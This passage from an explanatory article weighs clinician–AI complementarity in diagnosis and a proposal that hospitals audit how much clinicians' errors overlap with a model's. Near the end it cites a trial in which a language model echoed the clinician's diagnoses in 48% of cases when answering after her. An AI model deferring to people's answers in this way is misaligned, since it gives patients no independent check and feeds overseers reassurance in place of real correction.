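The evidence for that recovery is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared each AI group with the decisions made without AI, but did not report a test of 55% against 50%. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant either. The patients without AI always came first, so fatigue or haste may have contributed to the errors on later ones.

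Without AI, participants rated the difficulty of these patients' cases at 1.17 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4, although 38% of their treatment decisions were wrong. The average rose to 1.27 when the model withheld its wrong scores. Clinicians were then slightly more aware of the difficulty, but this didn't make them more accurate.

Participants who had used decision support tools before seemed to cope better with the message. They were as accurate as they had been without AI and missed two percentage points more treatments, compared with 13 points among those new to such tools. In the experiment with 140 radiologists, by contrast, experience with AI predicted nothing. The researchers did not test the difference between experienced and new users for significance, and the experienced participants were also older and more often physicians, so something other than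 experience could explain it.

If the effect is real, records of unaided diagnoses can make deferral look better than it is. Suppose the model is right 58% of the time on some kind of case, clinicians are right 62% of the time without AI, and their time costs nothing. Under the rule, the hospital would hand these cases to clinicians. But if clinicians are right only 55% of the time after reading that the model has deferred to them, the hospital should keep the model's answer. So h in the rule has to be measured with clinicians who know that a model is involved, rather than taken from old records.

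### Auditing error overlap at each hospital

A hospital can measure some of this before it buys a model by auditing how much clinicians' errors overlap with the model's, as Amoei and colleagues propose for language models. Clinicians and models may complement each other. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. But that result is an average over many models and cases, and it could differ for one hospital's patients.

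Amoei and colleagues give an example in which unaided clinicians and a model diagnose the same 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The observed rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high.

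The hospital would set its limits before the audit. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases in which an error could cause serious harm. If the shared errors occur mostly in certain kinds of case, the hospital could use the model only for the others.

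Sample size is a serious obstacle. In the example, if errors were independent, only about seven shared errors would be expected in 1,000 cases, far too few to tell whether the true rate is above or below the limit. According to Amoei and colleagues, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Every case needs a reliable reference diagnosis. If serious harms occur in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would be expected to include ten, enough to notice a problem but not to estimate its size.

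The suggested limit is also questionable. In the example, the clinician and the model err together 2.1 times as often as they would by chance, yet kappa is only about 0.10, and the model is right on 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be right on about 88. The limit would therefore lead the hospital to reject a model that could correct 84% of its clinicians' mistakes. Some excess is almost unavoidable, because a few cases are hard for everyone. The ratio also exaggerates the excess when errors are rare. If a clinician and a model each err on 1% of cases and share a tenth of those errors, the ratio is 10, even though the model is right on nine of every ten cases the clinician gets wrong. It would be more useful to compare the number of clinicians' errors that the model would correct with the number of new errors it might introduce.

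These counts show what the model could contribute, but not whether clinicians would accept its corrections and reject its errors. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who are using the model. Even if the model's errors are independent of the clinician's at first, they may not stay that way. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model repeated all of the clinician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 58 cases when it answered after her, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model that mostly repeats the clinician's diagnoses can't correct them, so they recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, and that a second, independent clinician decide when the two differ.

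The audit would also have to be repeated whenever the model changes substantially. A new version can be more accurate on average but less useful if its remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Amoei and colleagues concede that repeated audits will be hardest where vendors update their products often. They have not tried the proposal, and to their knowledge, no hospital has published such a count for its own cases.
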